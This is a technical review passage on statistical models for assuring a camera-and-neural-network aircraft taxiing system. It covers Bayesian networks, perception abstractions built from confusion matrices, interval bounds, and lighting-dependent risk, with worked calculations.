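In 2020, Asaadi and colleagues built a dynamic Bayesian network that combines all three sources. They based its arrows on what they knew about the aircraft, fitted its probabilities to flight simulator runs, and used the aircraft's motion to decide how far ahead it should forecast. They developed it from a simpler 2019 model that covered only the neural network.

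### A first model of the network's errors

In 2019, Asaadi and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to the errors in the network's cross-track estimates. The method assumes that similar images produce similar errors. For two images a distance d apart, the assumed correlation between their errors is

exp(−d²/(2ℓ²))

where ℓ determines how quickly the correlation fades. Suppose the network was 0.4 m out on one known image, and the correlation with a new image is 0.8. The predicted error for the new image is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 m, with a standard deviation √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 times the prior one. If the correlation is only 0.1, the prediction is 0.04 m and the standard deviation hardly changes. For an image unlike any in the training data, the model therefore predicts an error near zero but with a wide margin.

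Each colour image consists of 216,000 numbers, too many for this method. The researchers compared images by the values each produced in one of the network's inner layers, and compressed these further. They ran the network on 5,600 images taken at noon in clear and overcast weather, and chose 600 of them to train the Gaussian process. On the remaining noon images, 68% of the network's errors fell within one standard deviation of the prediction and 91% within two. A normal distribution would give 68% and 95%, so errors beyond two standard deviations were nearly twice as common as the model implied.

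In one clear-weather run, the model's uncertainty was very high for roughly the first 350 images, and some errors still fell outside two standard deviations. The researchers suspect that too few of the 600 samples came from that part of the environment. Uncertainty also rose in fog and at 6 pm, conditions absent from the training data, so they suggest using a rise in uncertainty as a warning of distribution shift.

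The Gaussian process compares images by the network's activations in one layer. If a shadow and a painted line produce the same activations, it gives the same confident prediction for both. The model also treats each image separately, so it cannot predict where the aircraft will go.

### The parts and where they came from

The 2020 model covers the whole loop. At each time step it has five variables: the true cross-track error, the network's estimates of cross-track error and heading error, the camera image, and a flag that marks unusual images.

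| Part | Details | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on cross-track error | 2 m either side of the centreline | Professional pilots |
| True cross-track error | Nine cells, the outer two running from 2 m to the runway's edges | Expert knowledge, inspection of the data, and limits on computing |
| Network's cross-track estimate | Six cells, with boundaries at 0, 1 and 2 m and the runway's edges | As above |
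| Network's heading estimate | Three cells, with boundaries at 3 and 20 degrees either side | As above |
| Arrows | Five, all ending at the present true position | Expert knowledge of causes and of the aircraft's motion |
| Outlier flag | Yes or no | Experts, prompted by the 2019 tests |
| Transition table | Probabilities of the next position cell | Simulator data and a uniform prior |
| Image classifier | 280 decision trees | Simulator data |
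| Length of forecast | Six steps of 0.33 s | Physics |
| Alarm threshold | 30% chance of being beyond 2 m | Engineers' judgement |

Three of the arrows start in the previous time step. The arrow from the previous true position represents inertia. The arrows from the two estimates are there because the controller steers by them, even when they are wrong.

The other two arrows, from the image and the outlier flag, start in the present step. The arrow from the image to the position runs against physical causation, because the aircraft's position determines what the camera films. Drawing it this way lets a classifier supply the probability of each position given the image.

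The model has no variable for the true heading. It uses the network's estimate instead, and the outer cells for that estimate are wide. At 5 m/s, a heading error of 3 degrees moves the aircraft 0.09 m sideways in one step, and a heading error of 20 degrees moves it 0.56 m, about the width of an inner position cell. Both errors belong to the same row of the transition table, which gives one probability for each transition and no interval to show this variation.

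### Filling the transition table

The table has a row for every combination of previous position, cross-track estimate and heading estimate, or 9 × 6 × 3 = 162 rows. Asaadi and colleagues used about 37,000 simulated images to build the model. If every image contributed one step, the average row would have about 228 steps. The real counts must be very uneven, because an aircraft seldom spends long beyond 2 m while the network reports that it is near the centre, and the rows for these rare cases matter most for safety.

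The researchers started from a uniform prior and chose the probabilities with the highest posterior density. This gives the same result as dividing each transition's count by the total for its row (k/N), so a transition that never occurred in a visited row gets a probability of zero. In a row with no data, the model gives all nine cells the same probability. The researchers see this as an advantage because unfamiliar inputs then produce a clearly uncertain answer.

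Equal probabilities do not necessarily produce an alarm. Two of the nine cells lie beyond 2 m, so the risk is 2/9, or 22%, which is below the 30% threshold. By that rule alone, an aircraft could keep taxiing when the model has no information about its position. The researchers also calculated the risk for a second limit of 1.43 m, which their industrial partners wanted for integration. Equal probabilities give a 44% chance of being beyond that limit, so a rule based on it might at least have slowed the aircraft.

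### Reading the image with decision trees

The researchers first tried to get probabilities from the image with the Gaussian process from 2019. For example, if the network estimates a distance of 1.5 m from the centreline and the Gaussian process predicts that this is 0.3 m too low, with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, the true distance is about 1.8 m and the chance that it exceeds 2 m is 0.16. The Gaussian process took too much computation for images, so they replaced it with the 280 decision trees.

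A decision tree sorts images into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions about pixel values. If 6 of the 10 training images in a group came from beyond 2 m, the tree gives a new image in that group a 0.6 probability of being from beyond 2 m. Training chose the questions by the Gini index, which is 1 minus the sum of the squares of each position cell's share of the group. The index is 0.5 for a group split equally between two cells and 0 for a group from a single cell, so a good question lowers it. The researchers sampled 100 data points at random and required at least 10 in each final group. If each tree had its own 100 points, it could form at most ten groups. That is very coarse, but averaging many different trees gives a more accurate result than any one of them.

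The transition table and the trees each give probabilities for the present position. A standard way to combine them is to multiply the two probabilities for each cell, divide by the share of the trees' training images that came from that cell, and rescale the results to add up to 1. Suppose the table gives a probability of 0.10 that the aircraft is beyond 2 m, the trees give 0.60, and 20% of the trees' training images came from beyond 2 m. The calculation is

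beyond 2 m: 0.10 × 0.60 / 0.20 = 0.30

within 2 m: 0.90 × 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.45

so the combined risk is 0.30/0.75 = 0.40, enough for an alarm. Without the division, it would be 0.14, and there would be no alarm.

This method assumes that, once the position is known, the trees' errors in successive images are independent. A shadow that causes errors in ten images in a row would therefore count as ten separate pieces of evidence.

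The outlier flag is meant for images that the trees cannot handle. When it is on, the model gives the image less weight in estimating the position. If the image gets no weight at all, the risk in the example falls back to the table's 0.10. Flagging a strange image can therefore lower the calculated risk, even though a strange image is a reason for caution.

### Forecast and alarm

To forecast, the model applies the transition table repeatedly without new images. Six steps of 0.33 s cover about two seconds. The researchers chose this forecast length based on how long the aircraft would take to run off the side of the runway after passing 2 m, given the runway's dimensions and the maximum taxiing speed.

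At each step, the assurance measure is the sum of the probabilities of the seven cells within 2 m. In one test scenario it was about 95% for the present moment, and the aircraft was in the model's most probable cell. The forecasts become less certain with each step, as they should, but some of that uncertainty comes from dividing the aircraft's position into cells. Suppose the aircraft drifts outwards by 0.086 m per step. In six steps it moves 0.52 m, so it can cross at most one boundary between cells that are 0.57 m wide. A table with a 15% chance of leaving the cell at each step implies a 22% chance of crossing two or more boundaries. The model would therefore predict a substantial risk that an aircraft between 0.85 and 1.43 m from the centreline will pass 2 m within two seconds, although it cannot drift that far in that time.

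If the aircraft should stop whenever the expected loss from continuing exceeds that from stopping, the 30% threshold implies that continuing beyond the limit is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as bad as stopping unnecessarily. That ratio would be very low for leaving the runway, but it may be reasonable for passing 2 m, which still leaves some room. The researchers did not derive the threshold this way, and they left a more principled treatment of such decisions to future work.

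### How well did it do?

Asaadi and colleagues tested the model on simulated taxi runs with two versions of the network, one trained on data from clear and overcast afternoons and the other on data from clear mornings and afternoons. For each image, they compared the true position with the system's result (whether the network's estimate lay within 2 m) and the model's result (whether the calculated risk was below 30%).

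Sensitivity here is the share of images from within 2 m that the system or the model correctly classed as within 2 m. Specificity is the share of images from beyond 2 m that it correctly classed as beyond 2 m. Low sensitivity means false alarms, and low specificity means missed danger.

| Network's training conditions | Test condition | System's sensitivity | Model's sensitivity | System's specificity | Model's specificity |
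|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 7:30 am | 0.85 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 10:15 am | 0.83 | 1 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Overcast, 7:30 am | 0.87 | 1 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Clear mornings and afternoons | Overcast, 12:15 pm | 1 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Clear mornings and afternoons | Clear, 11:45 am | 1 | 0.98 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

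The overcast test at 12:15 pm shows the largest difference. Of every 100 images from beyond the 2 m limit, the network's estimate identified 1 and the model identified 99. But the model's sensitivity fell to 0.8, so it raised a false alarm on one in five images from within the limit. If 1% of 10,000 images come from beyond the limit, the model flags 99 of those 100 and also 1,980 of the other 9,900, so only about 5% of its alarms are correct. An aircraft that takes three images a second and stops at every alarm would make little progress.

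The researchers describe themselves as "cautiously optimistic", which seems fair. They do not state how many test images were taken from beyond 2 m, so it is hard to judge how reliable the specificity of 1 is. Even if the model made no mistakes on 300 independent images, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%. Successive frames are far from independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

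The two answers also use different thresholds. The model raises an alarm at a risk of 30%, while the system counts as raising one only when the network's best estimate passes the limit. An engineer could make the network more cautious by treating any estimate beyond, say, 1.5 m as an alarm, which would raise its specificity and lower its sensitivity. A fairer test would vary both thresholds and compare specificity at the same rate of false alarms.

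### Is it the model or the second classifier?

The model contains its own image classifier, so it might do better only because its trees classify these images more accurately than the network does. This would be unsurprising if the trees' training data covered more conditions than the network's. Asaadi and colleagues state that the test conditions were new to both the networks and the model. But they built the model for both versions of the system from about 37,000 images of the networks' training environments, and had no access to the networks' own training images.

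The paper does not make clear whether they pooled the images. If they did, the trees used with the clear-weather network would have learned from overcast afternoons, which that network's training left out. An overcast runway looks much the same at 12:30 pm as at 12:15 pm, so the test would contain little that was new to the trees, while the network would face a kind of weather it had never been trained on.

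In the overcast test, most of the gain most likely came from the trees, because the network's estimate gave almost no direct warning. An estimate slightly below 2 m could still have been informative, and fitting the transition table could have captured this, but only from runs in which the network had a similar bias.

An engineer could separate the effects by testing the trees without the transition table, then the table and the network's estimates without the trees. Retraining the network on the trees' images would show how much comes from the data alone. The 2020 paper reports none of these comparisons. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, 2020) provides some evidence that better data help without any stochastic model. It describes searching for a taxiing network's failures and retraining the network on the results, which removed several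 failures and improved the whole loop's performance.

Even so, a better classifier would not replace the whole model, because it would not forecast the next two seconds or account for how a wrong estimate affects the aircraft's steering. The validation table compares only answers about the present position, so it tests neither ability.

The trees also use the same camera as the network, so dirt on the lens or an afternoon shadow could mislead both at once. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a different design that the aerospace company Collins built for the same taxiing task. Its preferred monitor calculates cross-track error from GPS velocity. When GPS is unavailable or less accurate, a conventional line-detection program takes over, and when neither works, the system relies on measured accelerations. Collins demonstrated the design with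 networks it had deliberately trained badly, such as one trained only on mornings and tested at 4 pm, and the monitor intervened. The paper gives no error rates, so we can't tell from these two sources which design is more accurate. But light and shadow do not affect GPS, so the Collins design should be less likely to fail at the same moment as the network.

### Why not learn the arrows from data?

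Asaadi and colleagues note that an algorithm could have learned the arrows as well as the probabilities. They decided against it because, with limited data, the problem can have several solutions or none that can be identified.

Even unlimited data is sometimes not enough to determine the direction of an arrow. Suppose 10% of images are outliers, and the network makes a large error on half of the outliers and on 10% of the other images. A model with an arrow from outlier to error would contain these numbers. A model with the arrow reversed would instead contain the share of images with large errors, which is 14%, and the share of outliers among images with and without large errors, which is 36% and 6%. Both models give the same probability to every combination of outlier and error, so they fit any data set equally well. Arrows from one time step to the next avoid this problem, since the future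 cannot influence the past, but arrows within a time step do not.

There are also many structures to choose from. Five variables can be connected in 29,281 ways without forming a loop, even before allowing for arrows between time steps. Algorithms usually choose a structure using a score that rewards fit and penalises extra probabilities. Under the Bayesian information criterion, a common score, each extra probability estimated from 37,000 steps must improve the log-likelihood by about 5.3.

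An algorithm that chooses arrows by a score could drop the heading arrow from the taxiing model, although anyone who has steered a vehicle knows that heading matters. Dropping it would reduce the transition table from 162 rows to 54 and remove 864 free probabilities. The score would favor keeping the arrow only if heading made the recorded next cell about 13% more probable on average. It might not, because a heading error of 3 degrees moves the aircraft only 0.09 m in one step, which seldom changes its cell. Weinert and colleagues did choose the arrows of their air-traffic model by a score, but they had more than 295,000 hours of flight data.

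Experts who draw the arrows by hand may forget one, and no calculation will reveal the omission. Asaadi and colleagues argue that their independence assumptions kept the number of probabilities in the table small enough to estimate without hurting performance. Their evidence is the validation table, but its results may be due largely to the trees. Comparing the model with versions that have an arrow added or removed would test the assumptions more directly.

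### On the aircraft and afterwards

Asaadi and colleagues took the model beyond simulation by working with their industrial partners to integrate the assurance measure into the aircraft's system. They also refined a display of the measure for the crew who observed the aircraft for safety.

DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes tests in the US defence research programme that funded the work. Teams from Collins, the University of California, Berkeley, and SGT, where Asaadi, Denney and Pai worked, tried their tools on Boeing's simulator and a small test aircraft. In the live exercise, the tools detected an obstacle and routed the aircraft around it, and stopped the aircraft when the camera's picture was noisy or obscured. DARPA does not say which team's tool did what, so these results cannot confirm the model's accuracy. Warwick reports in *Boeing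 Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing demonstrated machine-learning-based taxiing on a Cessna Caravan in a later project with EASA.

The researchers then studied what happens between runs. In *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Asaadi, Denney and colleagues (2020) proposed an architecture in which evidence from operation supports the argument that a system is safe. In a talk with the same title, Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) showed the taxiing display for cases such as a runway intersection without a centreline. The display gave the forecast, the probability of passing the limit, any warning of an unusual image, and the action to take.

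The talk also gave a rule for revising risk estimates. If an event occurred m times in N earlier runs, k further runs should produce about k × m/N more. If the actual number t is no higher than expected, the estimate stays as it is. Otherwise it becomes

(m + t) / (N + k)

Suppose 1,000 runs produced 5 events, so we expect 2 in the next 400. If there are 6, the estimate rises from 0.005 to 11/1,400, or 0.0079. The rule is cautious because it raises the estimate after bad results but does not lower it after good ones. Chance alone will often trigger an increase. Even if the true rate is still 0.005, there is a 32% chance of more than 2 events in 400 runs, and about an 86% chance of at least one increase over five such batches.

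Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, apply similar measurements to practical drift, the gradual loss of safety margins as operators relax precautions and see no harm. In their taxiing example, a run-time monitor is one of several barriers against leaving the runway, along with backup perception and emergency braking. In good weather, an airport that wants to clear its runways faster might allow larger cross-track errors or let the network keep control for longer. Each successful run would make the change look safe. But if the target is one sideways departure per million taxi operations, showing with 95% confidence that the aircraft still meets it would take about three million operations without a departure. Denney and Pai therefore also count failures of the individual barriers, such as when the backup should have replaced the network's perception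 and did not. These failures should be more common than departures, so an increase in them can reveal the drift much earlier.

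## How can known dynamics be joined to a measured neural network?

Asaadi and colleagues fitted one transition table to the whole loop. Changing the controller would make the table out of date, because the recorded transitions depend on how the old controller steered. The alternative is to model the controller and the aircraft's motion with equations, and measure only the camera and the network. Those measurements are used to build a perception abstraction, a table that replaces the camera and the network and gives the probability of each estimate for each true state.

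### Counting the network's mistakes

Păsăreanu and colleagues built such a table for TaxiNet, the network in Boeing's experimental taxiing system.

1. They divided the aircraft's position and heading into cells. The cross-track error has five cells, with edges at 1.6, 4.8 and 8 m on each side of the centreline. The heading error has three, with edges at about 11.7 and 35 degrees on each side.
2. They ran the network on 11,108 images with known positions and headings.
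3. For each true cell, they counted how often the network's estimate fell in each cell. Machine-learning engineers call the resulting table a confusion matrix and routinely make one anyway.
4. They divided each count by its row total.

The table for heading is as follows.

| True heading | Estimate: straight | Estimate: left | Estimate: right | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (0.675) | 2,139 (0.304) | 148 (0.021) | 7,035 |
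| Left | 91 (0.043) | 2,010 (0.957) | 0 | 2,101 |
| Right | 744 (0.377) | 211 (0.107) | 1,017 (0.516) | 1,972 |

The last step is to combine the tables with the rest of the loop. For each estimate, the controller's rules give a command, and the discretized equations of motion give the next cell. The result is an ordinary Markov chain in which the probability of moving to a given cell is the sum of the probabilities of all the estimates that lead there.

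The two tables have 34 entries in total, regardless of the network's size, so the analysis is fast. The model checker PRISM took less than 0.1 seconds to compute the chance of leaving the taxiway within 30 steps.

The table also remains valid when the controller changes. Scarbro and Mangal distinguish a change in how often the system visits each state, which a new controller causes, from a change in the error probabilities within a state, which new weather might cause. Each row of a perception abstraction describes a single state, so the abstraction remains valid when visit frequencies change but becomes wrong when the error probabilities do.

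### Two wrong turns, worked by hand

Păsăreanu and colleagues published their code, so anyone can check the first steps by hand. The aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead, and the controller can steer it straight, left or right.

It turns right if the estimates place the aircraft in the centre and pointing left, which has probability 0.842 × 0.304 = 0.256. It also turns right if they place the aircraft left of centre and not pointing right, which has probability 0.010 × 0.979 = 0.010. The chance of turning right by mistake is therefore 0.266.

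The aircraft is now right of centre and pointing right. A second right turn would take its heading past 35 degrees, which violates one of the two safety properties. This happens if the estimates are "centre" and "left", with probability 0.339 × 0.107 = 0.0363, or if they are "left of centre" and not "right", with probability 0.001 × 0.484 = 0.0005. The total is 0.037, so the chance of a violation in two moves is

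0.266 × 0.037 = 0.0098

Two wrong left turns add only about 0.000005 to the risk, because the network almost always detects when the aircraft is pointing left. Continuing the calculation gives a risk of 0.017 after three moves and 0.029 after four.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a runtime check that rejects an image if it produces certain patterns of neuron activity. They found these patterns using a separate set of 5,554 images, in which the patterns always accompanied an error of more than 1 m or 5 degrees. When the check rejects an image, the system takes another. Of the 11,108 images, 82.1% passed. Among these, the network recognised a straight heading 72.7% of the time, up from 67.5%. The two-move risk falls from 0.0098 to about 0.004.

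Every entry in the table is an estimate, so they then tried to put confidence intervals around the risks. This was much slower. Their tool first derives a formula for the risk in terms of all the unknown probabilities, then searches for its highest and lowest values. In two hours, it could not get beyond a horizon of four steps, which allows three moves.

### Only three headings

A risk of almost 1% in two moves seems very high for an aircraft that starts in the middle of the taxiway. The size of the heading cells may partly explain it. In the chain, one wrong turn takes the aircraft from the straight cell to an outer cell, and the next takes it past 35 degrees. This is accurate if each turn changes the heading by 23.3 degrees, the distance between the centres of neighbouring cells. But two turns of 15 degrees would take the aircraft only to 30 degrees, which is not a violation.

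The steering rule of Katz and colleagues, which Akinwande and colleagues restate, gives a sense of scale. Suppose the aircraft is on the centreline and the network wrongly reports a heading error of 23.3 degrees. The rule sets a steering angle of 0.44 × 23.3 = 10.3 degrees. At 5 m/s, with a wheelbase of 5 m, this turns the aircraft by about 10.4 degrees in the second before the next update. The heading would pass 35 degrees only after four such errors in a row. With the chain's error probabilities for the cells that the aircraft passes through, the chance of this is about

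0.266² × 0.037² = 0.0001

The published chain gives 0.029 for the same number of moves. Boeing's controller may steer more sharply than this rule, so 0.0001 is not a better estimate of the real risk. But the comparison shows that cell width could account for nearly all of the 0.029.

Wide cells can also make the chain understate the risk. An aircraft with a heading error of 11 degrees counts as pointing straight ahead, and the chain keeps it in the centre cell for as long as the controller keeps steering straight. But at 5 m/s, it would drift 0.95 m sideways every second and leave the centre cell in less than two seconds. The chain's result is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the risk.

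Păsăreanu and colleagues plan to use finer cells, which will need more data. Heading cells of 5 degrees and position cells of 1 m would give 224 combinations, with only about 50 images for each.

### Do errors come one at a time?

Multiplying 0.266 by 0.037 assumes that, once the aircraft's cell is known, the second misreading is independent of the first. But the two images may show the same shadow. If a shadow that caused the first wrong turn raised the chance of the second to one half, the risk would be 0.13 instead of 0.0098.

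The independence assumption matters even more for the runtime check, which stops retrying only after ten rejected images in a row. If each image fails independently with probability 0.179, the chance of ten failures is about 3 in 100 million. But some causes of failure, such as a dirty lens, would persist from one picture to the next. If an image that follows a failure fails 90% of the time, the chance of ten failures rises to 7%.

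Detection errors also persist over time in other fields. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) notes that an unsafe region that is hard to detect at one moment is likely to be hard to detect at the next, so it uses a more cautious safety bound. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's software loses track of the vehicle after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more lead to a crash. If the detector misses 10% of the time and the misses are independent, the chance that a given run of 14 frames contains only misses is 1 in 100 trillion. If the overall miss rate is still 10% but a miss follows a miss 90% of the time, the chance is about 2.5%.

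The chain also treats the position and heading estimates as independent. The second wrong turn usually requires the network to make two errors on the same image, reporting "centre" when the aircraft is right of centre and "left" when it is pointing right. If these errors always occurred in different images, the second turn would be almost impossible. If every image with the heading error also had the position error, the probability of the second turn would be about 0.11, and the two-move risk would rise to 0.029. The separate tables are consistent with both cases. Păsăreanu and colleagues chose separate tables for simplicity and say that a joint table would be more precise.

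### Mistakes that never appeared in the images

Nine of the 34 entries are zero because no test image produced that error. For example, none of the 398 images from the far left of the taxiway gave an estimate to the right of centre. By the 3/n rule of thumb, the true probability could still be about 0.0075.

Such an error would be dangerous in this cell, because an aircraft on the far left and pointing straight ahead leaves the taxiway if it turns left. In the chain, the chance of this is 0.008 per step, but it would be 0.013 if 0.0075 of the images gave an estimate to the right of centre.

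Păsăreanu and colleagues removed the transitions with no observations from their confidence analysis to save time. In one case they computed the intervals with and without these transitions, and the difference was very small. That case covered only two moves from the centre, too few for the aircraft to leave the taxiway, so it is weak evidence about longer runs. Their table also shows that the network mistook left for right in eight of the 5,997 images from the cells on either side of the centre, although they write that it never does.

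One suggestion is to analyse the network itself to prove that a particular error is impossible. Another is to use a probability interval that starts at zero, which *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* allows for transitions that are absent from the data but that the system's dynamics might permit.

### One table for bright light and another for the dark

All these probabilities also depend on whether the test images are representative. The overall heading accuracy was 70%, and if the 11,108 images were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 69% to 71%. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) divided the same images into bright and dark ones. The accuracy was 91.25% on the bright images and 53.87% on the dark ones, both far outside that interval.

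The kinds of error also differ between bright and dark images. When the aircraft was in the centre and pointing straight ahead, the network classified 964 bright images correctly and 44 as showing the aircraft pointing left. It classified 499 dark images correctly and made the same mistake in 621. A controller that acts on the estimates from the dark images would turn right more often than it went straight.

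Watson and colleagues made a table for each kind of light, using joint estimates of position and heading. They call a fixed number of steps in one environment a scenario. They summarise each scenario by the probability of an error from each starting state and the probability of ending in each safe state. One summary for bright scenarios and one for dark scenarios are then enough to analyse any sequence of the two.

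In one of their examples, a system has two safe states. From the first, a scenario ends in the first state with probability 0.6, in the second with probability 0.2, and in an error with probability 0.2. From the second, the chance of an error is 0.1. For two scenarios in a row, starting in the first state, the chance of an error is

0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34

Each taxiing scenario lasted 20 steps. Watson and colleagues calculated the highest risk for an aircraft with at least a 0.9 probability of starting in the centre and pointing straight ahead.

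| First 20 steps | Next 20 steps | Highest risk of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 0.030 |
| Bright | Dark | 0.323 |
| Dark | Bright | 0.368 |
| Dark | Dark | 0.551 |
| Pooled images | Pooled images | 0.307 |

The last row uses a single table for all the images, which is equivalent to sampling the lighting again at every step. It overstates the risk in good light by a factor of ten and understates it in the dark by almost half. Using separate tables also solves part of the independence problem, because darkness now lasts for a whole scenario, but it doesn't account for a shadow that falls across the taxiway on a bright day.

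When nobody can predict the light, Watson and colleagues use a bound that holds for any order of scenarios. They look for a condition on the starting state under which each scenario has a risk of at most ε and ends, if there is no error, with the condition still true. After k scenarios, the risk is then at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

For any mixture of bright and dark, ε was 0.306, so the bound is 0.52 for two scenarios and 0.84 for five. For bright light alone, ε could be 0.01, which gives a bound of 0.096 for ten scenarios. In practice, it would be better not to use this system in the dark.

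Watson and colleagues say that readers should take the high error probabilities "with a grain of salt", because the model keeps the coarse cells and simple dynamics of the earlier work. The comparison between bright and dark is more reliable than either figure, since both use the same cells. However, dividing the data leaves fewer images for each row. With 15 combinations of position and heading in each kind of light, the 11,108 images provide an average of 370 per row, and each row has 15 possible estimates.

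### Intervals for the errors in the table

A conservative model never makes the system look safer than it is. An engineer building one has to allow for the limited number of images and for variation in the error rate within a cell. Cleaveland and colleagues did both for their braking car, whose network outputs only whether it has detected an obstacle.

One method divides distance into cells and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for the detection probability in each, splitting the permitted chance of error among the cells. It then fits a logistic curve to all the data and widens each interval at both ends by the amount the curve changes within that cell. A model checker combines these intervals with a conservative model of the controller and the car's motion to find the lowest and highest probability of stopping in time.

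Choosing the cell size is a compromise, because smaller cells contain less variation but also fewer images. Suppose 181,000 images are spread evenly over 210 m, and the detection probability falls with distance as it does in Cleaveland and colleagues' synthetic test. For a cell where the network detects the obstacle half the time, the margins are roughly as follows:

| Cell width | Images per cell | Margin for limited data | Margin for variation | Resulting interval |
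|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 4,310 | 0.025 | 0.124 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| 1 m | 862 | 0.063 | 0.025 | 0.41 to 0.59 |
| 0.2 m | 172 | 0.15 | 0.005 | 0.35 to 0.65 |

The widening is more than the variation requires. In the 5 m cell, the true detection probability runs from 0.44 to 0.56, but the method adds the full difference of 0.124 at each end. The widening lets Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the true probability of safety lies within the computed range with the chosen confidence. The proof assumes that the detection probability varies within each cell by no more than the fitted curve indicates. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* replaces the fitted curve with a known limit on how quickly the probabilities can change. That makes the bound rigorous if the limit is right, but it is hard to see where an engineer would get such a limit for a camera and a neural network.

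### The emergency-braking test

Cleaveland and colleagues tried the method with YOLO11, an object-detection network, in CARLA, a driving simulator, using a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. They measured the network by driving towards the Prius 500 times at a constant 6 m/s from about 210 m away, which produced the 181,000 images. They estimated the true risk by running the complete braking system another 500 times, starting 50 m away at 20 m/s. Of these runs, 330 ended in a crash, a crash probability of 0.66 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.70).

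They compared four ways of turning the images into a model.

| Model of the detection probability | Did the computed range agree with the braking runs? |
|---|---|
| Observed frequency in each cell, without an interval | Never |
| Interval for limited data only | Only with small cells |
| Interval from the logistic curve alone | Not with small cells |
| Interval for limited data, widened for variation | At every cell width |

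The logistic curve alone did very well in the synthetic test, which favoured it. It was less reliable with a real network, so the full method's result is more convincing here. The real-network test is also fair because the measurements and the crashes came from different ways of driving. It shows that a table measured at a steady 6 m/s can be used to predict what happens when the car brakes from 20 m/s.

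The ranges in the synthetic test were very wide for large cells, and a wide enough range will always contain the right answer. Each run contributed about 362 images, less than a metre apart, so the 4,310 images in a 5 m cell come from only 500 runs. If each run's images in a cell were almost identical, the margin for limited data should be about three times as large. The system also crashed in two out of three runs. For a system that almost never crashes, 500 runs would be too few to check whether a model's prediction was right.

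### Intervals while the aircraft is moving

Scarbro and Mangal use similar intervals in their shield, which must infer the aircraft's position from the network's outputs. They place a Clopper–Pearson interval around each entry in the table, again dividing the permitted chance of error among the entries. With TaxiNet's 34 entries, the 0.675 entry would become an interval from about 0.657 to 0.693.

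An interval for each entry leads to an interval for the posterior. In their example, the system is in the first of two states with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The network then gives a report that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in the first state and 0.2 to 0.4 in the second. The posterior probability of the first state is lowest when the prior is 0.4 and the report is as uninformative as possible:

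0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54

The highest value is 0.87. If an action is safe only in the first state, a shield that requires a probability of at least 0.6 must block it.

A simpler shield lists the reports that are possible in each state but ignores their probabilities. Scarbro and Mangal show that such a shield can be too cautious to use. For example, TaxiNet can give any of its three heading estimates whether the aircraft is pointing straight ahead or right, so a list of possible reports can never distinguish these headings.

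Their model lets each error probability vary within its interval from step to step. This covers a change in conditions only if the new probability is still within the interval. An interval from 0.657 to 0.693 would not cover a change from bright light to dark, or a shadow that makes the same error much more likely in the next image.

Some researchers bound the size of the network's error instead of listing its probabilities. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) derives error bounds from test data, lets them vary with the state, and then uses the known dynamics to compute all the states the system could reach. This approach needs no table of probabilities, and it suits networks that estimate a continuous quantity such as distance. Scarbro and Mangal warn that the guarantees of conformal prediction can fail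 when a new controller changes how often the system visits each state, unless the method corrects for this.

### Replacing only the camera

A perception abstraction replaces the network with a record of its errors. Akinwande and colleagues instead keep the network and replace the camera with their image generator, which works from the state of the aircraft or car and a few physical conditions such as lighting. They then check whether the system is safe for every image the generator can produce within a stated range of conditions.

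Their generator was more accurate than earlier ones. On runway images, a version with 50,000 parameters matched unseen simulator images more closely than Katz and colleagues' generator with 2.76 million did. They ran the safety analysis on an emergency-braking problem, dividing the range of distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. With greyscale images from another group's earlier generator, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found a crash in each of the other 3,464. With colour images from their own generator, they proved 4,677 cells safe and found a crash in each of another 3,498, leaving 1,825 undecided.

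This approach handles lasting errors better than a table does because the analysis covers every sequence of conditions in the range, including one in which the same bad light persists throughout. But it gives no probabilities. A cell counts as unsafe if even one combination of starting point and lighting leads to a crash, however rare.

The analysis also takes a lot of computing time. The greyscale problem took 1,043 hours on a high-end graphics processor, and the colour problem had run for 550 hours without finishing. The time also depends on the network. In a ten-hour test with colour images, the analysis verified 120 cells for a small network and 10 for a larger one that estimated distance more than twice as accurately. With a perception abstraction, switching to a larger network means running it on the labelled images and counting again.

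## How can one tell that the chosen model is wrong?

A model can match its training data on average and still be wrong about the aircraft on the runway. This can happen when one of the model's states groups together aircraft that will go on to move differently.

### Two kinds of aircraft in one state

Suppose half of all off-centre aircraft are drifting outwards, with a 0.2 chance of leaving the runway in the next step, and the other half are returning to the centreline, with no chance of leaving. A model with one off-centre state gives a probability of 0.1 for all of them, which is half the true risk for the aircraft drifting outwards and too high for those returning.

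More invented figures show what happens over several steps. An aircraft drifting outwards leaves with probability 0.2, keeps drifting with probability 0.4 and turns back with probability 0.4. A returning aircraft gets near the centre with probability 0.4 and otherwise keeps returning. An aircraft near the centre moves off centre with probability 0.1, and always drifts outwards at first. Once off centre, it spends on average as many steps drifting outwards as returning. Counting transitions therefore gives the merged state a probability of 0.2 of getting near the centre, 0.7 of staying off centre and 0.1 of leaving.

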